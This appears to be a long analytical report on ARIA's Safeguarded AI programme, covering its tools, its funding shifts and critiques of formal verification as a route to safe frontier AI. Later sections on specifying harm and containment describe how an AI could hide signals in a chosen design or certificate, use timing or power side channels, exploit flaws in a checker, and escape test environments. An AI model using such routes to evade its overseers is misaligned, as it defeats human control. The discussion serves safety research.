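Baez had talked to several people in the programme, though by his own estimate not enough, and he apologised for any errors.

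In August 2026, however, ARIA's own list marked 15 of the 22 projects as active and only seven as closed. The closed projects were those of Kammar, Zanasi, Kosoy, Yoshida, Silva and Gogioso, and the Glasgow project of Master and Mihejevs.

Both accounts can be true, because a team can hold a grant without working on the toolkit. "Active" most likely means that ARIA still has a contract with the team. When ARIA later announced a change of director, it said the TA1 teams' contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. The difference is clearest in Master's case, since ARIA lists her Glasgow project as closed but Baez names her among the people working on the main line.

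The people Baez names belong to only four of the 15 active projects: those of Myers, Capucci, Hadzihasanovic and Staton. He left out many names, so the true number may be higher. Even so, several active teams are probably doing independent research that may not end up in the toolkit.

The narrowing made the merger feasible but put some of the mathematics at risk. Baez's three parts include no separate work on chance and ignorance, or on certificates. Ammann still wanted both in May 2026, so someone will have to express them in DOTS. Capucci and Myers's paper on joining proofs of stability has already done this for one kind of certificate, and others have extended the framework to systems whose next state is uncertain. Kammar's project, which was meant to supply a core language that all the others could translate into, had closed by August 2026. ARIA's list doesn't show whether anyone will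 use the project's results.

### Why ARIA dropped the machine-learning area

The theory strand's change of course was part of a much larger one. ARIA had reserved £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget and more than three times the total of the 22 theory awards, for one non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. It planned to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and then choose a winner.

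In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple explained why there would be no winner. Over the previous year, every new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought most of the skills the organisation was supposed to develop would soon appear in ordinary frontier models. Shortly before applications closed, he told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select nobody. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

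His evidence was a trend over four or five models, backed by measurements from METR, a non-profit organisation that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete. Those measurements mainly covered software. Writing a program takes different skills from training a neural controller together with a supermartingale that certifies it, so the trend alone didn't show that the machine-learning area had become unnecessary. Ammann's rewritten thesis offers stronger support. It cites an AI that proved olympiad-level theorems in a formal language, which is closer to what the gatekeeper requires. It also cites a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists, which would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

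Ammann moved the £18 million to the tooling area. That area was fully funded by May 2026, although she gives no breakdown by project. In her thesis, she gives a second reason for the change, which is that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The purpose of the tools changed too. In 2024 they were for certifying controllers of physical systems such as power grids. Dalrymple now wanted a general toolkit for mathematical assurance, which would also cover software, hardware, groups of AI agents and less formal knowledge. He hoped frontier AI companies would train their models on it. A model that learns to write code by passing tests can cheat, for instance by writing a pump controller that behaves well only at the water levels tested. A proof has to cover every level, which prevents that kind of cheating, but the model could still exploit a badly written specification.

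### New directors and a new application

Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as programme director between the interview of 28 November 2025, when he still held the post, and the revised thesis of May 2026, which gives her the title. The handover had probably happened by 1 April 2026, because the show notes for a podcast interview he gave later that year, Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, refer to a thread in which he announced his departure on that date. Most of the podcast is about his newer ideas on AI alignment, but ARIA listed him as the programme's Technical Advisor in June 2026. ARIA said the change was small in practice because Ammann had "effectively been running" the programme alongside him.

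ARIA also got a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, the DARPA project behind the helicopter test of the seL4 microkernel. Dalrymple and Ammann both cite HACMS as proof that verified software can withstand attack, and the programme's applications soon shifted towards such software.

Until then the applications projects had been about physical systems. Nine teams were starting work in the applications area in April 2025, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. ARIA let the nine projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few, but it cancelled the larger second phase and made cybersecurity the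 main application.

Dalrymple's favourite idea was a formally verified firewall for connections across the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for many signals that now travel over the internet. Suppose an attacker can send false readings to the tank's pump and make a high level look low. The controller's safety certificate is still correct in its world model, but the model assumes honest readings. A verified firewall could come with a proof of a statement like this:

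for every message m: if the firewall lets m through, then m came from the float switch

Dalrymple made the move partly because results come faster in information technology than in heavy industry, and he expected AI to change society sooner than he had once thought. He also wanted people to be able to check long research projects that AI agents carry out on their own.

The move also made the first demonstration less mathematically demanding. The statement about the firewall involves no probabilities, known or unknown, and no differential equations, which many of the 22 teams had worked on. Ammann describes progress in scope as moving from discrete systems to continuous ones, and from deterministic behaviour to probabilistic behaviour and then to behaviour with unknown probabilities. Most security software is discrete and deterministic, so a verified firewall would be valuable but would provide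 little evidence about whether the new languages can handle a power grid.

### What a user can do with CatColab

CatColab, a browser-based program for building models, is the most mature software connected with the theory strand. Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) announced the first version that October as "pre-alpha", meaning barely ready for outsiders. Topos demonstrated it at the programme's meeting in Bristol the following summer, and it had reached version 0.6 by June 2026.

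An engineer who wanted to model the waterworks could use it as follows:

1. She picks a "logic", which is a set of concepts that suits one field. According to CatColab's documentation, each logic should match the concepts that people in that field already use. One choice is the causal loop diagram. Baez (2025), in *ACT for Public Health*, explains that these are graphs with a sign on each arrow.
2. She enters the quantities "rain", "water level" and "pumping", and then the arrows between them. More rain raises the level, so that arrow gets a plus. A higher level leads to more pumping, which is another plus. More pumping lowers the level, which is a minus.
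3. She looks for loops and multiplies the signs around them. The loop from level to pumping and back has one plus and one minus, so the product is a minus and the loop corrects itself. If someone has wired the relay backwards, so that high water stops the pump, both signs are minus, the product is a plus, and the water level runs away.
4. She adds notes in ordinary language, and colleagues work on the same model.
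5. When the model needs numbers, she moves to a logic that allows them and runs a simulation.

The usual way to add numbers to a Petri net is a rule called mass action, which makes each event happen at a rate proportional to the product of the amounts that go into it. In the epidemic net from earlier, with 990 susceptible people, 10 infected people and an infection constant of 0.0005, the rule gives 0.0005 × 990 × 10 = 4.95 new infections a day. If a fifth of the infected recover each day, that removes 2, so the number of infected people grows by about 3 a day. The Topos Institute's blog published two posts on extending this rule in the spring of 2026, and one in November on turning a model of a food chain into differential equations.

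CatColab therefore covers the first step of the gatekeeper workflow, in which people write a world model together. It also helps with the audit, since an engineer can spot a wrong sign more easily in a drawing than in a page of equations. But signs cannot show that the risk of an overflow is below 1/100, and simulation can test a model but cannot prove anything about it.

### The categorical core

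Ordinary programming languages already let people write programs about categories, but their compilers don't check the laws. For example, a programmer might change the functor that translates the float switch and the relay into tables of probabilities so that it rounds every result to two decimal places. Translating each device and then multiplying would give 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, whereas translating the connected devices would give 0.86. The changed translation doesn't preserve composition, so it isn't a functor, but an ordinary compiler would accept it because its inputs and outputs have the right form.

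Master and Mihejevs's project in Glasgow was about a type theory in which programmers could write categorical concepts directly as code. There, "functor" can be a type like "whole number", and the compiler can reject the rounded translation until the programmer shows that it preserves composition. That project has closed, but work on related questions continues at Topos, which published a type theory for one kind of double category in October 2026 and was advertising for another type theorist the next month.

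The best-documented candidate for the categorical core is alifib, an experimental language and proof assistant from Hadzihasanovic's project. He describes it in *alifib, the language of higher-dimensional diagrams*, a post in a notebook that the software research lab Ink & Switch runs for the programme. He doesn't call alifib the core, but Baez named him as one of the core's builders, and alifib fits the description.

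In alifib a program is a diagram, and so is a run of the program. Hadzihasanovic's first example has two letters, a and b, and one rule, "swap", which turns ab into ba. A user starts with the word abab. The software finds the two places where the rule applies and highlights them, and the user clicks on one. Three clicks might give:

abab → baab → baba → bbaa

The software records how it turned abab into bbaa as a diagram, with the letters of abab along the bottom, those of bbaa along the top, and three beads in between that show where letters changed places. Anyone can inspect this diagram, replay it or paste it into a larger one. In another example, the software calculates 57 × (12 + 30) and returns the entire calculation, ending in 2394.

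Hadzihasanovic built alifib this way because a fault in a compiler or machine can make even a verified program run incorrectly. In alifib the rules of calculation are part of the program, and the kernel checks each step of the run against them. In a gatekeeper, the nine sums that check the tank's certificate could become a diagram, and a regulator could then recheck every step without trusting the computer that did the sums.

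Alifib already works in a browser, and AI agents can use it too. An agent may propose any step, and the kernel accepts or rejects it as it would a person's. A paper on the language is under review. The published examples, however, are rewriting games, binary arithmetic and short proofs in category theory. None involves chance, and a record of every step could become very large for a calculation of practical size.

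Lynch, the other builder Baez named, has been working on a project called geolog. In *An introduction to the geolog project*, Lynch (2026) credits it to several researchers in the programme and admits that it has "some controversial theses". The software company Obsidian Systems (2026) hosts a copy of an early prototype. In it, the user writes a theory, which lists the kinds of things there are and the axioms they obey, and then an instance, which lists actual things. The axioms have the form "if A, then B", where A and B may contain "and", "or" and "there exists".

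The prototype then uses a method called the chase to work out what follows. Suppose one axiom is that if x drains into y and y drains into z, then water from x can reach z. If the instance shows that tank 1 drains into tank 2 and tank 2 into tank 3, the chase adds the fact that water from tank 1 can reach tank 3. If another axiom requires every pump to have a power supply and the instance lists a pump without one, the chase adds an unnamed supply for it. The method can run forever. This would happen if an axiom required every supply to have its own backup supply, because each backup would need another.

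Version 0.1.0 of the prototype has more than 30,000 lines of code and 168 tests, all of which pass, according to notes that Obsidian Systems hosts with the code. According to the same notes, the prototype is a research tool that has solved only toy problems about Petri nets and is not suitable for industrial verification.

### A database that checks proofs

Today's proof assistants store proofs in text files and are designed for human authors. Ammann expects large numbers of AI agents to work on one world model at once, and she wants a database for them that stores models and proofs as structured objects instead of text. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the database would merge the copies later. It would accept only changes that came with whatever proof they needed.

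The tank shows why merging is the difficult part. The always-on controller has an overflow risk of 0.68 per cent, and the limit is 1 per cent. Suppose two agents change the model at the same time:

| Change | Overflow risk from level 3 |
|---|---|
| A new pump, with which the level rises with probability 0.34 instead of 1/3 | 0.83 per cent |
| A rule that the pump stays off at level 1, so that it doesn't run dry | 0.97 per cent |
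| Both changes | 1.19 per cent |

Each agent can prove that its own version is safe. The two changes affect different lines of the file, so Git, the program that most software developers use to merge their work, would combine them without reporting a conflict, even though the merged tank breaks the limit. In Ammann's design, the database would reject the merge and report which requirement fails.

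The database would also save work by rechecking only what has changed. If an engineer alters the pump rule at level 9 and keeps the same eleven numbers as the certificate, only the sum for level 9 needs rechecking. In a model with millions of parts, this might cut the time for a check from a day to a second.

People interested in the programme discussed the problem early on, in a 2024 mailing-list exchange titled *version controlling worldmodels in safeguarded AI*. In it, Quinn Dougherty doubted that the difference between two world models had a natural definition. Changing 1/3 to 0.34 alters a few characters but raises the risk by about a fifth, while renaming every variable alters nearly every line without affecting the risk. A year later, the newsletter *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* still described the programme as wanting version control that doesn't flatten specifications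 into plain text.

Dalrymple told the Cognitive Revolution podcast that programmers had begun to write such a database and that the code was on GitHub. He called it "very, very early". The name Kolm comes from the episode's introduction and notes, parts of which an AI model wrote, and the automatic transcript leaves a gap where he says it. He described Kolm as a decentralised database that checks proofs while many contributors are still building them. People would later be able to use it from inside Lean, a popular proof assistant, and to import proofs that Lean had checked. Importing them would save much work, but the guarantee would depend on Lean's kernel as well as Kolm's.

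It is unclear how Kolm relates to geolog, which has much the same purpose. Ink & Switch's *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI* describes geolog as a project to build shared, auditable data structures on top of Automerge, the lab's software for merging copies of a document. In its 30-month contribution to the programme, the lab also aims to build GAIOS, a workspace where people and language models can do safety-critical work together, and Clearcut, a set of collaboration tools for the programme's mathematicians. Ink & Switch admits that the programme will probably not achieve all its goals, but expects the parts to be useful on their own.

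### Petri nets with data

The example applications are the most concrete part of the main line. A September post in Ink & Switch's *ARIA SgAI Notebook* (2026) describes a kind of coloured Petri net that can model supply chains, truck fleets and chip factories. Each token in a coloured net carries data, unlike in an ordinary Petri net, where all tokens in a place are alike. A token for a pump, for example, could record the pump's age and wear.

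The data can change continuously according to a differential equation while the token stays where it is. It can also determine which events are possible. In one of the post's examples, a product may go to a customer only if it has more than a year of shelf life left. Finally, the data can affect how soon an event happens. Each possible event gets a random delay, and the event with the shortest delay happens first.

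Suppose an old pump breaks down at a rate of 0.05 a day and a repair crew arrives to service it at a rate of 0.2 a day. The chance that the pump breaks before the crew arrives is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.2), or 20 per cent. If a new pump breaks down at a rate of only 0.01 a day, the chance is just under 5 per cent. An ordinary Petri net would need a separate place for each age of pump.

These nets combine continuous change, chance and competition for resources, which is most of what a model of a waterworks needs. They could therefore become a popular language even if DOTS never does. For the theory strand, they are a test of whether the general framework can accommodate a language that engineers would choose.

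The software for all this is at very different stages:

| Software | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| CatColab | Build, share and simulate models | Released, version 0.6 |
| alifib | Calculate and prove things with diagrams | Working experiment, open to the public |
| Geolog | Store structured facts and work out what follows | Early prototype |
| Kolm | Check and merge very large proofs | First code |
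| GAIOS | Let people and AI work together on critical tasks | In development |
| Links between Kolm and Lean | Reuse existing proofs | Planned |
| World-modelling tools for supply chains and power grids | Certify real systems | Planned for the end of 2027 |

### The reference thesis

Everything in the last row depends on the reference thesis, which should define the languages. Baez reported in November 2025 that Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write about 300 pages by September 2026. Dalrymple confirmed the month on the podcast and described the thesis as hundreds of pages on how to combine all types of mathematical modelling at many scales. He expected programmers to implement it in 2027.

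The 300-page book does not seem to have appeared. Topos published twelve posts on its blog between the start of September and 23 November 2026, and none of their titles announces it. The authors may have shared a draft inside the programme, or they may be late.

According to Ammann's thesis of May 2026, the toolkit has to give the languages an exact meaning, define the operations for joining systems, specify a format that computers can store and compare, and collect theorems about which properties survive when systems are joined. It should also work for any state space that is σ-compact, meaning that a sequence of compact pieces covers it. Water levels with no upper limit qualify, because the ranges from 0 to 1, 0 to 2 and so on cover them all. This is far more general than the finite sets in many of the published results.

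Libkind and Myers's paper on DOTS and the later papers on composing certificates probably contain some of this material. But programmers can't easily work from papers with different notation and assumptions, and any choice they make in the meantime may conflict with the final definition. If the thesis appears at the end of 2026, programmers will have a year to implement it before the programme ends.

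### The cybersecurity call

The teams in the applications area don't have to wait for the thesis, because Ammann wants them to use whatever AI and formal methods can already do. Their call for proposals was open from 18 May to 1 July 2026. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, each "blue team" would receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build and verify a piece of security-critical software. A single "red team" would receive £2 million to £3 million to attack the results. A typical blue team would get more than ten times as much as the median theory project.

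ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists £20 million for the whole call, to fund three to six blue teams. The teams must prove the key security properties of production-grade software, make AI central to the work, and state which kinds of attack their proofs cover. Ammann's examples of suitable targets include cryptographic libraries, operating-system kernels and compilers.

A red team is useful even when the proofs are correct, because an attacker can look for what the proofs leave out. Suppose a program checks an eight-digit code one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit. A proof can show that it accepts only the right code. But the program takes slightly longer for each correct digit at the start of the code, so an attacker can find the digits one by one by timing it precisely, in at most 80 guesses instead of 100 million.

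ARIA has not yet announced the winning teams. In early December 2026, five months after the deadline, it said it would name them "in the coming months". By then it had reopened the call to new blue teams, with quarterly reviews and a first cut-off on 31 October, and reserved the right to make no awards in any round. Blue teams will work in eight-week sprints, and a team that starts in January 2027 will have time for six sprints before the programme ends.

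## Whether the guarantees can reach frontier AI systems

A verified firewall would be useful, but it would not achieve the programme's original aim of making a frontier AI system safe to use. One way to get a guarantee about such a system is to prove something about the model itself. The other is to prove nothing about the model and use only the outputs that come with a valid proof, as the gatekeeper does.

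### Proving things about the model itself

In his 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple asked for a language that could efficiently store a neural network with 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and still let people reason about its inner structure. He didn't ask for a proof about the network. AI companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but a 2026 model may well have about 1 trillion parameters, which is 10,000 times as many.

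Proofs become difficult at much smaller sizes. In one common type of network, each neuron is either on, passing on the signal it receives, or off, outputting zero. Once we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula. But 13 neurons have 8,192 possible on-off combinations, and 300 neurons have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Bound propagation avoids checking every combination, but the ranges it computes tend to widen from layer to layer, and large language models have many layers.

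Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to decide what to prove. For the tank, the property is that the water stays below level 10, but nobody has an equivalent for a chatbot. Ammann wrote in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* that natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. She also largely agreed with the AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had called the weights of the models behind chatbots completely intractable to reason about.

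The physicist Max Tegmark is more hopeful. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated process analysed the network and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. His team then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data. An engineer could run the program instead of the network. This works when a short program can replace the network. That is unlikely for a language model, since programmers tried for decades to write programs with such abilities by hand and did not succeed.

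The gatekeeper avoids these problems because its proofs are about an output, such as a rule for running a pump. But it can make frontier AI safe to use only if the world model covers what matters, people can specify harm, the AI finds the proofs and stays contained while doing so, and developers and governments adopt the method.

### What the world model leaves out

Andrew Dickson attacked most of these assumptions in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which Ammann considers one of the two most substantive critiques. His main point was that proofs are about symbols rather than the world, where harm happens. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had proved that bugs in the onboard software would not make that software fail, but they had proved nothing about short circuits or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed,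 and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would raise the success rate from 50 to about 60 per cent.

Dickson wrote that supporters of these methods hope to guarantee a failure rate of zero, which the programme doesn't claim to do. Agustín Martínez Suñé pointed out that they instead set a limit on the probability of harm, like the tank's 1/100. But that probability still comes from a model, so the correction doesn't answer Dickson's main point.

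Ammann answers with the less specific kind of model described earlier, which can be accurate without being exact. Dickson doubted, for example, that anyone could measure a real system's starting conditions precisely enough. The tank's certificate doesn't need a precise measurement, because its numbers rise with the water level. A proof that the risk is low enough from level 3 also covers levels 0, 1 and 2, so the engineers only have to know that the tank starts no higher than 3.

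A model may have to be very vague to cover everything that could happen. To allow for the storm in the earlier example, the engineers would have to let the chance of the level rising go up to 1/2 even with the pump on. The upper probability of an overflow would then be 30 per cent, and the checker would reject every controller, so nobody could use the model even though it was true. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment under Ammann's reply, called it "risible" to claim that models of this kind can be both sound and informative.

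They disagreed most sharply about biology. Dickson argued that to predict whether a new virus is dangerous, scientists would have to simulate it inside a whole human body for years. The best cell simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of the life of a specially simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann replied that scientists could check whether any protein in the virus, paired with any protein on the surface of human cells, would let the virus in, without having to predict the illness. If no pair would, the virus can't infect anyone. The check would wrongly reject some helpful gene therapies, but it would not miss an infectious virus.

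In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds had said that proofs about biology would take about a thousand years of progress. He pointed out that such proofs would need quantum chemistry, and that scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Ammann's check would also miss DNA that does harm without infecting anyone, such as a sequence someone inserts directly into human cells, another of Dickson's examples.

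Steve Omohundro proposed a simpler solution, in which a board of experts would list safe DNA sequences and the gatekeeper would stop a synthesis machine from making any others. A small program could do this check because it would only have to compare strings of letters, without having to answer a question about biology. The machine would still need protection against tampering. It also couldn't make a new AI-designed drug until the board had studied it, so some of the benefit of powerful AI would be lost.

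In his 2026 interview with the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple still defended explicit world models. He argued that good scientific theories are short, while good engineering designs can be too complicated for anyone to understand. People would audit the theories, and the AI would have to prove that, if the theories are true, its design is safe. He stressed that such a model is a set of assumptions for proofs, not a simulation of the future. It couldn't be used to forecast the weather 15 years ahead, but it might support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent. He thought the audit could take many thousands of scientists, perhaps hundreds of thousands, with help from AI.

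Omohundro had already argued in the comments on Dickson's essay that physicists have complete laws for everything in everyday life. Another commenter replied that engineers rarely derive their models from those laws. They use one set of approximations for optical fibres and another for friction, fit both to measurements, and build in large safety margins to suppress whatever they can't model. The reply seems right, and it weakens Dalrymple's argument, because a proof about a waterworks would depend on those approximations. Ammann's own example has the same weakness. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber of the bat. The robot can beat most people, but nobody has proved how far the springs differ from real rubber.

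Ammann's last line of defence is a monitor that compares events with the model and switches to a backup if they disagree. The tank's engineers could set an alarm at level 8. With the pump always on, the water gets that high in about 3 per cent of runs if the model is right, but in more than a third of runs in the storm. An alarm is therefore good evidence that the model is wrong. But the pump is already on, so the alarm helps only if there is a backup, such as opening a drain, that still works in a storm. The engineers can't use the original model to prove that it will.

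### Specifying harm

Ammann thinks people could list the states that the system must stay out of in each application, such as an overflowing tank, without having to define harm in general. A backup controller, as in the 2024 plan, would make the proof easier. Anyone could also inspect the requirements. By contrast, when a company trains a chatbot on a written constitution, it is hard to tell how the document affects the chatbot's behaviour. Each application would be narrow, but people could build many of them.

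This works for a pump, but a commenter under Dickson's essay gave a harder example. Suppose an old database server somewhere on the internet has an undiscovered flaw that a certain sequence of ordinary requests triggers. To specify that a new program will never send that sequence, someone would have to describe all the machines the program might reach, including their unknown faults. A rule that the program must not affect anything would be easy to write, but it would make the program useless.

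Robin Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. He shows that even simple versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. But solvers often succeed on NP-complete problems in chip verification. The database example is more troubling, since faster computers wouldn't help.

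Omohundro would protect the database instead. An engineer who designs a server can prove a statement like this:

for every sequence of requests r: the server handles r correctly

The engineer doesn't need to know who sends the requests or why. This is a good answer for machines that people can redesign, but it doesn't help with humans, who also receive messages from AI systems. Dickson mentions that a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so checking that every image is real would not prevent deception.

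Dalrymple proposes asking the most powerful systems only questions that have a single best answer. If several answers were acceptable, an AI could choose the one that served its own purposes. It might hide a message in a design, or pick a controller that fails in exactly the conditions the world model leaves out.

In the tank example, there are 512 possible rules for setting the pump on or off at each level from 1 to 9. Only two meet the limit of 1/100: always on, and on everywhere except level 1. An AI allowed to propose either one could use the choice to send a signal. If the engineers also ask for the lowest possible risk, only "always on" is left, and the AI can either supply it or refuse. But many lists of numbers would certify that rule, so the certificate could carry a message too. It would be safest if only the checker saw the certificate.

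Real designs would need many more tiebreakers. For a face mask, Dalrymple imagined starting with cost, weight and efficiency, then adding perhaps 50 criteria that nobody really cares about, such as the smoothest shape. The AI would have to prove that only one design is best.

A commenter under Ammann's reply had asked how much economically valuable work would fit such a restriction. Dalrymple estimated on the podcast that it would be 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. He gave no calculation and acknowledged that this is far less than unrestricted AI could do.

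### Whether AI can find the proofs

The evidence here has changed a great deal since 2024, when Dickson expected major help from AI only with the arrival of superintelligence, if at all. For *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked ordinary language models to write programs that met them, with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, 44 per cent in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, and 27 per cent in the proof assistant Lean. On the easier task of proving an existing Dafny program correct, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. In mathematics, the leading systems now solve more than 90 per cent of a standard set of olympiad-level problems, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*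 (2026). Ammann had given the best rate as 63 per cent in her reply to the critics.

These were mostly small, separate tasks. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified a complete operating-system kernel down to the individual steps of a RISC-V processor. The kernel, xv6, is a small Unix-like system that students use, with 6,657 lines of code. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of the kernel, and AI agents wrote much of it. The project took 102 days, including developing the method.

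One of their theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. This has to hold when several processors run at once and when the power fails at any moment. A proof assistant checked the proofs, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't have to read them. But they planned the work in detail and helped design the specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

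*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents both wrote and verified, and estimates that the cost of this level of assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40. Dickson's prediction therefore looks wrong for ordinary software. But he had accepted that AI would get better at proving things. His main doubt was about models and specifications, and the new results give it some support.

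While verifying the xv6 kernel, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in it. They also found one in the official RISC-V model of the processor and another in the tool that translates this model into Lean. The processor model corresponds to the gatekeeper's world model. It contained an error even though it describes a machine that people designed and documented, so a model of a city's water supply would probably contain many more.

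In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined what verification had proved about programs. They rebuilt another group's system and gave it simple programming tasks. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. But Dafny can check a program's result only if the programmer has written down what it should be, and only 5.3 per cent of the accepted programs included such a statement. Only 1.9 per cent connected it to a separately defined specification. For most of the others, the verifier had confirmed little more than that the program was well formed and would finish, so the 99.1 per cent figure doesn't measure correctness. Vempaty and colleagues don't blame the system for the missing statements, because the example in its instructions had none either.

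Their own system requires every verified program to refer to a specification. Even so, 11.5 per cent of the verified programs on one set of tasks and 14.8 per cent on another failed hidden tests. In their example, a program should find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a result of at least zero, so a program that always returns 0 passes. On a set of contest problems where the AI had to do every step from reading the description to delivering a working, verified program, their system succeeded in 7.8 per cent of attempts. The best previously published figure was 5.5 per cent.

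AI is therefore much better at proving a given statement than at working out which statement people need. *The Prover Is the Judge* includes a case in which the proof was correct but nobody had specified the property that mattered. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends special care when AI writes both the specification and the proof, including tests that run a program on many random inputs. Ammann likewise argues in her 2026 thesis that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to concentrate their auditing there.

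All these results, like a verified firewall, involve discrete software, so they are little evidence that AI can find proofs for a power grid. The best evidence for that is still the work on neural certificates.

### Keeping the AI contained

On the podcast, Dalrymple called containment "the easy part". He admitted that nobody can yet reach the highest of the five security levels the research organisation RAND has defined for AI developers. He expected developers to be able to reach it within a few years, because they already have to protect their models from spies. He thought containers could then hold even a superintelligence for another 20 or 30 years.

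In 2026, AI agents left the test environments their developers had put them in. A formally verified container might do better, but the proof would have to cover the right property. One of the most important things to prove about a container is that it prevents leaks, in which one program on the machine passes information to another. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem does not yet rule these out. A commenter under Ammann's reply added that an AI could also send signals by taking longer or using more electricity to answer some questions.

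An AI might also evade the guarantees by exploiting errors in the gatekeeper's checker. A person who makes an honest mistake in a proof is unlikely to make one that the checker misses, but a powerful AI trying to get its output accepted might search for such a mistake. The same applies to errors in the world model, so the more capable the AI is, the fewer errors the checker and the world model can be allowed to contain.

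The agents that helped verify xv6 were an ordinary commercial product, and their users gave them long instructions and worked with them for months. That was reasonable for a small operating system, but it is very different from the 2024 plan, in which nobody talks to the dangerous system at all. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030. Her toolkit is meant to work without blind trust in AI, but she acknowledges that how much it can achieve depends on how aligned and reliable the models are.

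### Whether anyone would adopt it

Even if all of this worked, the gatekeeper would protect people only from AI systems whose owners used it. In 2024 the programme hoped to demonstrate a way of using AI that was much safer than giving people an unrestricted chatbot, while the riskiest systems might not yet be on general release. ARIA now says that progress has "falsified" the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both helpful and harmful uses might not become openly available. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

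Dalrymple blames the incentives. Late in 2025, Reuters reported a large Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. Dalrymple thinks the project was enough to rule out a general slowdown, even if it fails, because China's leaders have good reason to believe it will succeed. He added that some companies and governments would now prefer a race even if everyone else could be made to slow down.

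His own figures suggest that the offer was never very attractive. In the 2024 thesis, restraint made sense for rival powers only if it yielded more than about 5 per cent of the benefits of unrestricted AI. He estimates that tasks with unique answers make up 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. The two percentages measure different things, but if unrestricted AI could eventually do most work, the benefits of restraint would be only just large enough. A small error in the estimate would then reverse the conclusion. Hatfield-Dodds had similarly objected that verified tools are too uncompetitive to replace generally capable AI.

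Governments could try to require guarantees by law. Tegmark wants to ban the release of artificial general intelligence without a quantitative limit on its risk, as it is illegal to sell drugs without one. The comparison suggests a weaker standard than proof, since drug companies provide statistical evidence from trials. Such a law could make companies in one country accept costs they would not accept voluntarily, but it would not bind their foreign rivals.

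Rival powers would also need to check each other's compliance. Dickson asked how anyone could know that a proof is about the machine in front of them. He saw no way to tell for a chatbot on the internet. He expected that people would have to inspect the hardware continually, which AI companies would be unlikely to allow. Ammann proposes attaching proofs to machines with cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. Companies could also prove, without revealing secrets, that they had kept to a limit. These methods could reduce the need for inspections, though somebody would still have to check that the hardware was genuine.

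### What Dalrymple still believes

Dalrymple still thinks that people could contain a superintelligence, give it narrow problems with unique answers, and check its proofs against an explicit model of the world. But he has given up the assumption behind everything he did from 2022 to 2025, that every group with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use AI in this way or in an equally safe one. In 2022 he expected the work to take five to ten years, but he now says that the tools would have had to be ready already to prevent dangerous systems from coming into use.

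He still thinks a smaller agreement is possible. The United States and China could restrict the most capable models to vetted organisations, since that would limit misuse without stopping either country from competing.

His view of AI has changed even more. He now expects that some AI will be rogue but a great deal will have good values, and that the good systems will be able to defend people if they cooperate. Mathematical proofs would help these systems trust one another's work. According to the podcast's title, he estimates the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent.

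Part of Dalrymple's evidence is experimental. A model trained to write insecure code may also start to praise Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of a single scale, so that training in one virtue should strengthen the others. But the experiment shows only that bad behaviour can spread from one area to another, so his conclusion about virtue needs separate evidence. He says he gives more weight to his own impressions of recent models, some of which have struck him as increasingly wise, than to the experiments, but other people can't easily check those impressions.

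Dalrymple also argues that groups of AI systems would be safer than single ones. Suppose 20 systems decide by majority vote, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of turning against its users each day. If they fail independently, the chance that 11 or more do so on the same day is about 2 in 10²⁸. If they are copies that all fail for the same reason, the chance is 1 in 1,000, or about once every three years. He thinks that giving the systems different instructions would probably make them different enough, and that using models from different companies would be better still. The safety of the arrangement depends on the systems being different enough, which has not yet been shown.

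### The case for verified critical software

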